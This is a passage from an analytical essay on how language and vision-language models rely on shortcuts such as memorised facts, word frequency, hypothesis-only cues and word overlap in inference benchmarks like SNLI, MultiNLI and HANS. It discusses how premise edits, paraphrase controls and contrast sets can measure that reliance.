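A model that drew inferences only from the premise would have scored the same in every row. The share of "entailed" answers that were correct changed much less, and for GPT-3.5 it rose slightly, from 62% with the original names to 69% with common ones. Together with the scores, these shares imply that GPT-3.5 answered "entailed" about 46% less often once the names no longer matched a familiar fact. Familiar names had made it more likely to accept a hypothesis, whether or not the premise entailed it.

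McKenna and colleagues also split the data by whether memory and the correct label agree. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and the conclusion is well known, so memory helps. In the reverse direction there is no entailment, but the conclusion is just as well known, so memory misleads. On a scale where random answers score 0 and perfect ones 100, the models did as follows:

| Model | Memory agrees | Memory misleads | Agrees, with placeholders | Misleads, with placeholders |
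|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

The premise must have had some influence on all three models, even though the second column looks alarming. A model that relied on memory alone would do worse than random there, because its memory would always favor the wrong label. The last two columns help to show how much of the gap memory explains. When placeholders prevented the models from recognizing the facts, the gap shrank by 40 points for LLaMA and 36 for PaLM, to less than a third of its size. For GPT-3.5 it shrank only from 74 points to 48, so most of that model's difficulty with these items must have another source.

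The prompts may have encouraged the use of memory. The Levy/Holt task has the form "Given [premise], is it true that [hypothesis]?", and a person who knows that Bush is a Texas politician might reasonably say yes. However, the models chose between entailment, neutral and contradiction after four worked examples with explanations. Instructing them to ignore outside knowledge also made little difference.

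*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares attestation bias with the success of hypothesis-only models. The effects are similar, but attestation bias comes from pretraining, while hypothesis-only models succeed because of how people wrote the dataset. Rewriting the hypotheses in a benchmark such as SNLI would therefore remove a clue from the dataset, but no change to a benchmark can remove facts the model has memorized. The paper instead tries to exploit the bias by having the model generate factually true variants of the original problem and using its answers to them as extra evidence.

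### Common and rare verbs

McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, based on word frequency. Whiskey that "consists chiefly of" alcohol also "contains" alcohol, but the reverse doesn't hold. "Contains" is the more common expression, so a model that accepted an entailment whenever the hypothesis had the more common verb phrase would get both directions right.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found this pattern in all four datasets they examined, though its strength varies widely. In MultiNLI, the verbs in entailed hypotheses are on average only 5% more frequent than those in their premises, but in a collection of inferences known as entailment graphs, they are almost six times as frequent.

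For their adversarial test, they divided Levy/Holt into pairs that follow the pattern and pairs that break it. A pair breaks it if the premise entails the hypothesis but has the more common verb, or if there is no entailment and the hypothesis has the more common verb. They scored four open models before and after fine-tuning on the entailment graphs, using the area under a performance curve (higher is better):

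| Model | Follows the pattern | Breaks it | Follows, fine-tuned | Breaks, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

All four models did worse on pairs that break the pattern than on pairs that follow it, by 8 to 14 points before fine-tuning and 16 to 25 points after. The gap widened because the three smaller models improved by 7 to 18 points on pairs that follow the pattern. On pairs that break it, two models gained a point or two and the other two lost one to three. Fine-tuning taught the smaller models something that helps only when the pattern holds and does little harm otherwise. These results don't support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to reason against the pattern.

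The entailment graphs contain valid inferences about things that aren't true, so a model can't solve them from memory. Training on them closed off that shortcut but strengthened another. The crowd-written edits to SNLI had a similar side effect.

The frequency cue, however, comes from the language itself rather than from how datasets were annotated. Cheng and colleagues checked pairs of verbs in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found that general verbs occur about three times as often as specific ones. For example, "talk" is more common than "whisper", and anyone who whispers also talks. Because inferences from the specific to the general are valid, comparing word frequencies is a fair way to guess the correct answer in any ordinary text.

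This also makes the adversarial test harder to interpret. Pairs that break the pattern are unusual inferences, which might be difficult even for a model that never uses frequency. Replacing a verb with a rarer synonym could separate this difficulty from reliance on frequency, because it changes the verb's frequency but not the label. The experiments compare different sentence pairs instead.

This frequency clue complicates tests that edit the premise. A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect it because it depends on both sentences. Replacing "contains" with "consists chiefly of" in the premise changes the correct label, but it also reverses which sentence has the more common expression. A model could therefore follow the edit perfectly just by comparing how common the two sentences' expressions are.

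### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models on pictures that conflict with memory. They edited images of familiar things, for instance adding a third leg to a chicken and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models that accept both text and images to count. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", and people reviewed all of the images and rejected unclear ones.

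The researchers first tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1. On unedited pictures, all five counted correctly every time. These are their average accuracies after the edits:

| What the edit changed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Animals: one leg added | 2.1 |
| Game boards: one row or column added or removed | 2.3 |
| Logos: stripes, circles or other parts changed | 6.1 |
| Flags: one star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 |
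| Number grids: one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 |
| Optical illusions: correct answer reversed | 23.7 |
| Chess sets: one piece removed or replaced | 26.3 |

The paper reports a mean accuracy of 17.05%, but excluding the original, unaltered illusions would lower it to about 13%. About three quarters of all answers matched the number the researchers predicted from common knowledge or, for the grids, from the surrounding cells. People with limited time to look scored between about 45% and 96%.

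Two changes that don't affect the correct label support the idea that recognizing the subject triggers the usual answer. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Removing the background, which makes the subject harder to recognize, raised accuracy from 17% to 38%. An instruction not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised accuracy by less than two points.

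The perfect score on unedited pictures doesn't show that the models can count, though, because remembering the usual number gives the correct answer there, just as the clue did on SNLI's easy examples. An experiment with hints suggests that counting was a large part of the problem for some models. The researchers showed o4-mini and GPT-4.1 a labeled picture of an animal with five legs and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number. GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. o4-mini gave the usual number in only 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only to 8.3%. About 79% of its answers were now neither the usual number nor the correct one.

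To see where the information gets lost, Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model with a separate visual part. A simple classifier could distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy using the output of the visual part, and 89% using the last layer of the language part. But the model itself answered "four" for almost every five-legged animal. In the terms of the last-layer experiments on Waterbirds, the model represented the extra leg, but that representation had almost no effect on the output.

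There are two reasons for caution. An image generator added the fifth leg in a separate editing step, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg. The model was also poor at counting in general. When it had to distinguish four plain rectangles from five, where memory doesn't help, it was right only about 66% of the time, compared with 99% for the classifier.

### When the picture wins

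Sticking to the usual number is not always a mistake. Suppose that one photo of a chicken in 10,000 shows three legs, and that a model's visual part reads the number correctly 95% of the time and otherwise confuses two with three. If it reads "three", the probability that there really are three legs is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.002.$$

The best answer is still "two". A model that has learned the right balance for ordinary photos will therefore fail on edited ones unless its visual recognition is extremely accurate or the prompt signals that oddities are more likely. Qiu and colleagues' networks showed the same kind of balance.

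If this is right, models should follow a picture over memory when the picture is easy to read, and with colors they do. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) tested models on pictures of everyday objects in the wrong color. Asked what color "this" object was, the models correctly gave the color in the picture more than 80% of the time. Asked what color "most" objects of that kind are, they often still gave the color in the picture, though they had answered correctly when the picture showed the normal color. The picture overrode memory even when the question called for memory. A color covers the whole object, while an extra leg or stripe is a small detail that a model has to locate and count, which would explain the difference from Vo and colleagues' results.

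*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies what happens inside models during such conflicts, using 469 recolored images, such as one of a blue strawberry. It includes only cases in which a model answers both kinds of question correctly. That suits a study of the mechanism, but it leaves out the failures, so the paper can't show how often models answer from memory instead of the image.

Tests of this kind also need a control. On the optical illusions, four of Vo and colleagues' five models did well on the originals and badly on the altered versions, as expected if they answered from memory. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did the opposite, scoring 43% on the originals and 66% on the altered versions. The altered versions alone would have suggested that it used the images best of the five, when it may just have preferred one answer. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) includes a control. It tests 15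 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on classic illusions, and measures both whether a model changes its answer when the altered picture requires it and whether it keeps its answer when only irrelevant details or the wording of the prompt change.

Newer models' scores vary widely on the images with extra legs and stripes. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which scored 30.7%, and Grok 4, which scored 17.7%. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 28.0% for GPT-5.2, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77.4% for the company's own Seed2.0 Pro. The two sources may not have used exactly the same questions, but the range from 21% to 77% within the model card's table is too wide for such differences to explain.

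The top score shows that large models can learn to follow a picture even when it contradicts strong memories. It is less clear why Seed2.0 Pro does so much better. Vo and colleagues found that Moondream-2B, a tiny model trained to count and point at objects, got 74% of the animals right, while the five much larger models averaged 2%, so training in counting can matter more than size. The edited images have also been public since 2025, and a developer could have trained on similar ones. That would give the model exceptions to its usual rule, which helped BERT and RoBERTa with overlapping words in MultiNLI. A high score would then be weaker evidence of how the model handles other pictures that contradict what it has learned.

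## What a changed prediction can and cannot establish

A model that said "contradiction" says "entailment" after someone rewrites the premise. Researchers have taken such changes as support for several claims, and the stronger ones need much more evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The output depends on the context | A change in the model's probabilities when only the context changes |
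| The output moves to the correct label | A label chosen in advance, with edits toward every label |
| It moves because of the edited meaning | Controls with equally large changes of wording but the same meaning, and controls with the same telling words but a different meaning |
| The model infers | Success on many kinds of inference, including combinations that learned associations would get wrong |

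One changed prediction can establish the claim about dependence. A fine-tuned classifier such as RoBERTa always gives the same output for the same input, so if the output changes when only the premise does, the premise affected it. A language model that samples its answers must be run repeatedly. Tests with the 2022 edits also checked whether the new prediction was correct. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the last two claims and how often the clue still determines the prediction.

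### Estimating how often the clue wins

Suppose that a model answers from the target alone in a fraction $r$ of cases, and otherwise uses the full input with its usual accuracy $a$. After a label-changing edit, the clue still favors the old label, so the model is wrong whenever it answers from the target. Its accuracy on edited items is

$$e = (1-r)\,a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = 1 - \frac{e}{a}.$$

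RoBERTa averaged 73.3% on the SNLI edits and 91% on the test set, which gives $r \approx 0.19$. BERT scored 54.3% on the crowd workers' revised premises and 90.4% on the original pairs, which gives $r \approx 0.40$.

These figures are only illustrative because the formula assumes that edited items are no harder than the originals. If a model that uses the full input is less accurate on edited items, its accuracy on them, $a'$, should replace $a$ in the formula. Disputed labels alone might lower $a'$ to about 83% for RoBERTa, which would reduce $r$ to 0.11. The same correction would lower BERT's $r$ to about 0.34. If $a'$ were 73.3%, RoBERTa's $r$ would be zero, meaning that it never followed the clue and the edited items were just harder.

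Assuming that a model answering from the target is always wrong after the edit has the opposite effect and makes $r$ too low. Such a model can be right if its earlier answer was wrong and happens to match the new label. The hypothesis-only network that Kaushik and colleagues trained scored 15.4% on revised premises. If BERT also scores 15.4% whenever it ignores the premise, its $r$ rises to 0.48. The corresponding limit for RoBERTa is about 0.23.

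A single $r$ also hides large differences between label changes. The formula gives 0.54 for neutral examples edited to entailment but 0.14 for neutral examples edited to contradiction. The hypotheses in both groups were written to be neutral and carry the same kinds of clue, so the strength of the clue can't explain most of this difference, and something about the edits themselves must contribute.

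### When any change of wording changes the answer

Changing the premise also changes its length, vocabulary and sentence structure. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call such an edit a *compound treatment*, a term from causal inference for an intervention that changes several things at once. Their main example is a test for gender bias. They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't matter and swapped all the gendered words. An 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions.

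The answers that changed when the researchers changed the gender do not by themselves establish bias, because the model also changed 14.1% of its answers when they paraphrased a sentence in each question and left the gender alone. The difference between the two results is about seven questions.

Their procedure would work for premise edits too:

1. Measure what share of the tokens (words or pieces of words) the edit changes.
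2. Have a language model paraphrase the original, changing the same share to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, use the closest one that doesn't change more than the edit did.
3. Run the tested model on the original, the edit and the paraphrase, and compare the two rates of changed answers.
4. Draw a new sample of questions from the original set, with replacement, and compute the difference between the rates again. Do this thousands of times.
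5. Take the share of samples in which the edit did not change more answers than the paraphrase. This is the p-value.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the p-value was 0.272, so the data don't show that gender mattered more than wording. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038). This is some evidence that gender had an effect, though most of the changes after the gender swap would probably have occurred with any edit of that size.

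A control paraphrase needs to match the size of the edit because larger paraphrases change more answers. In a separate set of 100 patient descriptions, Yang and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whether the patient could manage at home. Paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, while those that altered 60% changed 14%. A premise edit like the one that moves a girl from a green field to the Sahara replaces much of the sentence, so changing "lush" to "verdant" would be far too small a change to serve as a control.

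To check that the method could detect a real effect, the researchers swapped the gendered words and asked whether the patient was male. The two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, at least 84 percentage points more than after paraphrasing. The researchers also checked for false positives by making the patient a year older, which should not affect the answer. For the smaller model, this edit had no significant effect on four of five measures and a borderline effect on the fifth.

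Paraphrases sometimes alter the meaning slightly, which makes the control too strict, so a real effect may fail the test. Counting changed answers can also miss an effect that is too small to change the answer. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide from a biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. Changing the text from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. But the probability was usually so close to 0% or 100% that swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that an edit had no effect on the model.

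### Why the direction of the change matters

Gender shouldn't affect those medical answers, so Yang and colleagues could only compare how often the answers changed. When an edit changes the correct label, we also know what the new answer should be. There is no reason to expect general instability to favor that label, so accuracy on the new label is stronger evidence than the rate of changed answers.

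With three labels, a model that changes a correct answer at random after an edit has two other labels to choose from. If it changes 14% of these answers, it will reach the new correct label about 7% of the time. If it changed all of them, it would be right only half the time, but it would score 100% on the attentiveness test by Elazar and colleagues, which counts any change.

RoBERTa's 73.3% is well above that limit of 50%. BERT's 54.3% on the crowd edits is only just above it, so the direction of the changes alone is weaker evidence for BERT. The argument also depends on the plausible assumption that BERT doesn't change its answer after every edit, which a matched paraphrase could have tested.

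However, instability isn't always random. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that damaged text can push a model's answers toward one label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single label to 87% of MultiNLI items with the nouns removed, compared with 52% of intact items. If unusual premises pushed a model toward "contradiction", edits meant to produce contradictions would seem to succeed.

RoBERTa's results don't fit a drift toward a single label. Averaged over the two starting labels, its accuracy was 66% for edits to entailment and 77% each for edits to neutral and to contradiction. A model that drifted toward one label would do very well on edits to that label and badly on edits to the other two. Where drift occurs, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for it by subtracting each label's average score over all items before picking the highest-scoring label. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%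 of its margin over chance with this correction and 22% without it.

The argument from direction fails when there are only two labels, as in δ-SNLI, because any change from a correct answer is a change to the new label. Those edits need to be compared with paraphrases instead. Srikanth and colleagues' later work allows a rough comparison. RoBERTa-large gave different answers to two paraphrases of the same problem only about 10% of the time, while the 2022 model chose the new label for about 75% of the edits. The two models differ in size, and the edits changed more words than the paraphrases did, but sensitivity to wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

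### Patterns that need both sentences

A model can move to the correct label for a reason that has little to do with what the sentences mean. Feng and colleagues built an artificial version of SNLI to show this. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair of code words gave away the label:

| Premise contains | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
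|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so a model given only one sentence can't use its code word to predict the label. A model given both sentences can use the two code words to get every example right without understanding English. If an edit replaced A with C in the premise, this model would correctly change its answer from entailment to contradiction, and the change would depend on the premise and the hypothesis together.

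SNLI has no code words, but some ordinary words have a similar effect. BERT's accuracy was 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% with the last noun of the premise added. This 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which are usually called "hard".

To find out what this model had learned, Feng and colleagues looked up the training examples that it represented most similarly to a given test example. For the crying boy and the noun "camera", these were captions of children smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses about crying. The model had evidently learned to use "camera" as a sign of smiling, even when its input didn't mention a smile.

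Their second example is less clearly an artifact. The noun "train", from a caption about a toy train, helped the model accept the hypothesis that a boy is playing with toys. Feng and colleagues consider the extra noun useless to people, but a person who had to guess might also associate "train" with toys. Some of the 15% may therefore come from ordinary knowledge of words. The figure also compares two separately trained models, so part of it could be variation between training runs. On the other hand, a model given the whole premise can link many more words to the hypothesis than a model given only the last noun.

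### The same words with another meaning

An edit that rearranges the words of the premise can test whether a model relies on such links. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. The label changes even though the hypothesis and the words in the premise stay the same.

HANS, the test set from *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, contains many sentences of this kind. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen designed it around three rules that usually work in MultiNLI:

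- *Lexical overlap*: accept any hypothesis made up of words from the premise.
- *Subsequence*: accept any unbroken run of words from the premise. This rule wrongly derives "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- *Constituent*: accept any complete phrase or clause of the premise. This rule wrongly derives "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

For each of the three rules, they wrote five templates that agree with the rule and five that break it, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was implausible.

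By their count, 2,158 training pairs in MultiNLI support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it. (Tu and colleagues counted 727 exceptions, presumably because they defined overlap differently.) About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as when "I don't care" is paired with "I care". A model can label these correctly by using a second shortcut about negation, without learning anything about word order.

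All four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MultiNLI labeled nearly every hypothesis in HANS as entailed. On the examples where this was wrong, most of their accuracy scores were below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT did best on lexical overlap, but its accuracy varied widely with the construction. It was right 39% of the time when the premise joined two nouns, as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". BERT was never right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

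BERT probably encoded enough grammatical information to do better. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that it distinguishes subjects from objects well enough to make verbs agree, and they attribute its failure largely to MultiNLI, which provided little training signal for using that information in inference. A model trained on such data can therefore use the premise on most examples and still fail to account for word order when the label depends on it.

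Larger models do better on the HANS examples without entailment. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, report 12.9% accuracy for BERT-base and 56.2% for RoBERTa-large. BERT-base has not improved with ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in training data, reports 9.5% on the lexical-overlap examples without entailment. Training BERT to rely less on the shortcuts the method found raised this to 54.3% and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by about one point, but the result varied greatly between runs.

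A general language model's performance can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models did poorly on HANS without worked examples and much better with even one. The researchers found almost no HANS text in the data they used to train two similar models, so memorization is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the worked examples came from the benchmarks themselves, and the model may learn from a HANS example that shared words aren't enough to establish entailment.

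### How much of the HANS failure is due to overlap

Joshi and colleagues question whether low scores on HANS measure reliance on word overlap. They selected MultiNLI examples in which more than 80% of the words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise. On the pairs that were not entailments, BERT-base was right 82.5% of the time and RoBERTa-large 93.6%. If high overlap alone were enough to make these models answer "entailment", they would have failed on these pairs too.

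Many HANS sentences also use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives or "Probably the artists saw the authors". A model that has trouble with these will do badly on HANS even if it doesn't rely on overlap. The MultiNLI examples, however, may be too easy, since some of them contain the negation clue. The models' true reliance on overlap probably lies between the estimates from the two sets.

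The same problem affects every label-changing edit. To keep the clue and change the label, an editor has to put something new into the context, and a model may fail because it doesn't understand the new material. We therefore can't infer $r$ directly from accuracy on the edited examples.

### The girl, the ox and the Sahara

RoBERTa could have solved the ox example just by associating "Sahara" with "desert". Srikanth and Rudinger's bag-of-words check can't rule this out, because their classifier doesn't link words across the two sentences.

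A further edit could distinguish the two explanations by keeping "Sahara" and taking the girl off the ox. The table shows how three imaginary models would label the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert":

| Premise | Correct label | Reads only the hypothesis | Links "Sahara" to "desert" | Uses the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A girl walks an ox in a green field (original) | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
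| A girl leads an ox across a green meadow | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| A girl sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara | Entailment | Contradiction | Entailment | Entailment |
| A girl walks through the Sahara beside an ox that carries her bags | Contradiction | Contradiction | Entailment | Contradiction |

The 2022 test included premises like the first and third. These can rule out a model that uses only the hypothesis, but the other two models' answers match each other on both and differ only on the last premise. A model that always predicted "contradiction" would also get that premise right, so the score should measure consistency across all four premises, as with contrast sets.

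Newer models do well on at least one related test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected new examples, including 148 pairs whose hypotheses avoid the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Each of the eight large language models labeled between 93% and 98% of these pairs correctly, so the models can evidently make these inferences without those clues. The pairs were probably easier than average, though, because the researchers kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label. They also didn't control for associations between the two sentences.

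### What passing and failing show

Gardner and colleagues, who introduced contrast sets, wrote that the sets have "only negative predictive power". A wrong answer on a correctly labeled example shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong near that example, but correct answers can't show that the boundary is right everywhere nearby, because no editor can write and label every variation.

This limit applies to claims about a model's overall competence, but edits can still provide positive evidence for weaker claims. If a classifier's predictions follow even a few premise edits, that proves it uses the premise in those cases. If they follow most of the edits, that shows it often uses the premise correctly. The 2022 conclusion that models learn to use context is one of these weaker claims.

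If a model passed 300 independent edits without an error, that would give 95% confidence that its failure rate on edits of the same kind was below about 1%. It would not support any conclusion about other kinds of edits. For example, if every edit in a set introduces words related to the hypothesis, the set will contain no example like the girl walking beside her ox, however large it is.

### When every single-word clue is suspect

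All of these tests assume that one can tell a shortcut from a legitimate cue. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict criterion. In a *competency problem*, no single feature of the input carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{for every feature } x_i,$$

where a feature might be the presence of a particular word. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can also occur in sarcastic or negated sentences. Someone who understands the language decides from the whole sentence, so by this criterion any correlation between "amazing" and the label is spurious.

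The researchers then model how annotators introduce such correlations. In the model, an annotator thinks of an unbiased example. If a certain word occurs with the less expected label, the annotator rejects the example with probability $\rho$ and thinks of another. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with the expected label becomes $1/(2-\rho)$, so rejecting half of the unexpected cases raises it from 50% to 67%. Collecting more data from the same annotators doesn't lower this share, and it makes even small deviations from 50% statistically detectable.

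One test on SNLI, which has three labels, checked whether each word occurs with one label more than a third of the time, correcting for a vocabulary of 28,000 words. Under its threshold, a word that occurs 100 times would count as a clue if about 57% of its occurrences had the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times would need only 36%. The test therefore flags frequent words such as "for", "to" and "near", which don't appear in lists of the words most skewed toward one label.

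These weak clues also seem to affect models. The researchers gave single words as input to an SNLI-trained ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the strongest statistical link to that label than for the words with the weakest link. One-word inputs are very unlike SNLI examples, as the researchers acknowledge, so the size of the effect in real sentences is uncertain.

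### How often an edit should change the label

The 2021 paper also derives a condition under which edits remove clues from a dataset. Let $p$ be the share of examples with a certain word that have the label 1. If editors leave the word in place and change the label with probability $s$, the new share is

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)s.$$

With $s = 1/2$, this is always one half, however strong the clue was. With $s = 1$, it is $1-p$, so the clue is as strong as before but now favors the opposite label. By the same reasoning, with three labels the clue becomes uninformative at $s = 2/3$, which is the proportion of revised examples in a set that combines each original SNLI premise with revised premises for the two other labels.

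The paper's full result is that edited data are free of single-word clues only if the original data were already unbiased, the edits flip every feature, or the edits change the label half the time. Only changing the label half the time is practical, because flipping every feature would mean inserting every missing word into every sentence. The proof assumes that the features and the edits to them are independent of one another and of the label changes. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues say that no human editing of real text meets these assumptions, and they recommend the result only as a guideline.

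Two of the contrast sets from 2020 fit this pattern. In BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the typical word had a label-change rate of 43%, and most of the clues disappeared in the edited questions. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many clues as the originals.

The same arithmetic applies to testing. If half of the edits keep the correct label, a model that changes its answer after every edit fails on that half.

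### Clues that a good reader also needs

Joshi and colleagues object that a model has to use some of these "spurious" words. In their example, the premise is that the differential compounds to a hefty sum, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The label is contradiction, and removing "not" would change it. A model that ignored negation to avoid a shortcut would get this example wrong.

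They describe the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let $Y(x_i)$ be the label an example would have if it contained the feature $x_i$, and $Y(\neg x_i)$ the label if something else took its place. The *probability of necessity* applies to examples that have the feature and the label $y$:

$$\mathrm{PN} = p\big(Y(\neg x_i) \neq y \mid x_i,\, y\big).$$

The *probability of sufficiency* applies to examples that have neither:

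$$\mathrm{PS} = p\big(Y(x_i) = y \mid \neg x_i,\, \neg y\big).$$

A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency for the review's sentiment, since replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change whether the review is positive. "Not" often has a high probability of necessity for contradiction but a low probability of sufficiency, because adding it to an arbitrary hypothesis needn't produce a contradiction. Word overlap is similar for entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis removes both the overlap and the entailment.

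To test whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature such as the director's name, one can replace the feature and check that the prediction stays the same. That test would penalize a good model if applied to "not", because changing that word should often change the prediction. A test for "not" has to keep the word and change other parts of the input, as a label-changing edit to the premise does.

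An experiment with RoBERTa-large supports the distinction. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about word overlap from the model's internal representation, its accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap dropped sharply. Removing information about an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks they had added to some examples, made little difference. A method that erases every known clue can therefore also erase information the model needs for inference.

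### Informative words and words that matter

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes a related objection to the idea of competency problems. In a set of restaurant reviews, "pizza" and "amazing" might both correlate with positive labels. A criterion based only on correlations treats the two words alike, even though changing "pizza" to "sushi" preserves a review's sentiment and changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

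The two properties can also come apart in the other direction. Suppose that four reviews are equally common:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| It was delicious | Positive |
| It wasn't delicious | Negative |
| It was bland | Negative |
| It wasn't bland | Positive |

The words "was", "wasn't", "delicious" and "bland" each occur once with each label, so none of them predicts the label on its own. But replacing any one of them with its opposite reverses the label. A dataset can therefore satisfy the strict criterion even when the label depends on every word.

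Such a balance is extremely unlikely in real text. In Eisenstein's model, negation would have to appear in exactly half of the positive reviews and exactly half of the negative ones, and larger grammars would require many more such coincidences. Almost every word will therefore correlate with some label. No statistical test can identify which of these correlations are harmful, so Eisenstein concludes that identifying them requires knowledge of the task.

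Someone making a label-changing edit only has to judge the correct label for the new pair, and doesn't need a theory of which words are spurious. This makes the edits less vulnerable to Eisenstein's objection than a list of suspicious words, but they depend on people agreeing about the labels.

### A stronger test

Existing tests mainly lack a way to vary the clue while keeping the difficulty of the edit constant. One could write two versions of each hypothesis with the same meaning, one with a strong clue and one without it, such as "The woman is sleeping" and "The woman is having a nap". One would then use a hypothesis-only model to confirm that the first version favors contradiction much more strongly, and pair both versions with the same edited premises. If RoBERTa followed the edits less often with "sleeping", the clue would be the likely reason, since the inference required is almost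 the same. The accuracy without the clue would also replace the unknown $a'$ in the estimate of $r$.

Each hypothesis would have a set of premises like those for the girl and the ox. The set would include the original, a paraphrase, premises that make the other labels correct, and one that keeps the words that hint at the label but changes how they relate to each other. The paraphrase should change as many words as the label-changing edits do. Editors should work without seeing any model's answers, and some should work only from instructions about grammar, so that the edits include swapped subjects and objects, conditionals and negation as well as changes of scene.

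Several people should label every pair, because disputed labels become a larger share of the errors as models improve. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. If the correct label is unclear after a premise edit, we can't tell whether a model's apparent error comes from reliance on a clue or from a reasonable difference of opinion.

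The test also needs several baselines. Feng and colleagues' result suggests training one on the hypothesis plus a single word of the premise. A high score would show that simple links between the sentences still predict the new labels. Large language models should also be tested without the context, since they may know answers that a simple classifier can't learn from the questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. A classifier trained on the yes-or-no questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer. But language models without the passages kept 64–89% of their margin over chance, most likely because they already knew the facts.

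Evaluations should first report how much an edit changes the probability of the intended label, compared with the change after the matched paraphrase. They should then report the share of complete sets that a model gets right, because this measure penalizes both ignoring an edit and reacting to every edit. Results should be reported separately for each pair of old and new labels, because an average could hide a weakness like RoBERTa's on neutral-to-entailment edits.

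The number of edits needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. An 80% chance of distinguishing an accuracy of 73% from one of 91% requires about 70 edits in each group. Distinguishing 85% from 90% with the same chance requires about 700. Testing the same edited premise with both versions of the hypothesis would reduce these numbers, since much of the variation between items would cancel out. Most of the 2020 contrast sets took one to three minutes per edit. At that rate, even the larger test would take a few weeks of writing, plus the time for labeling.
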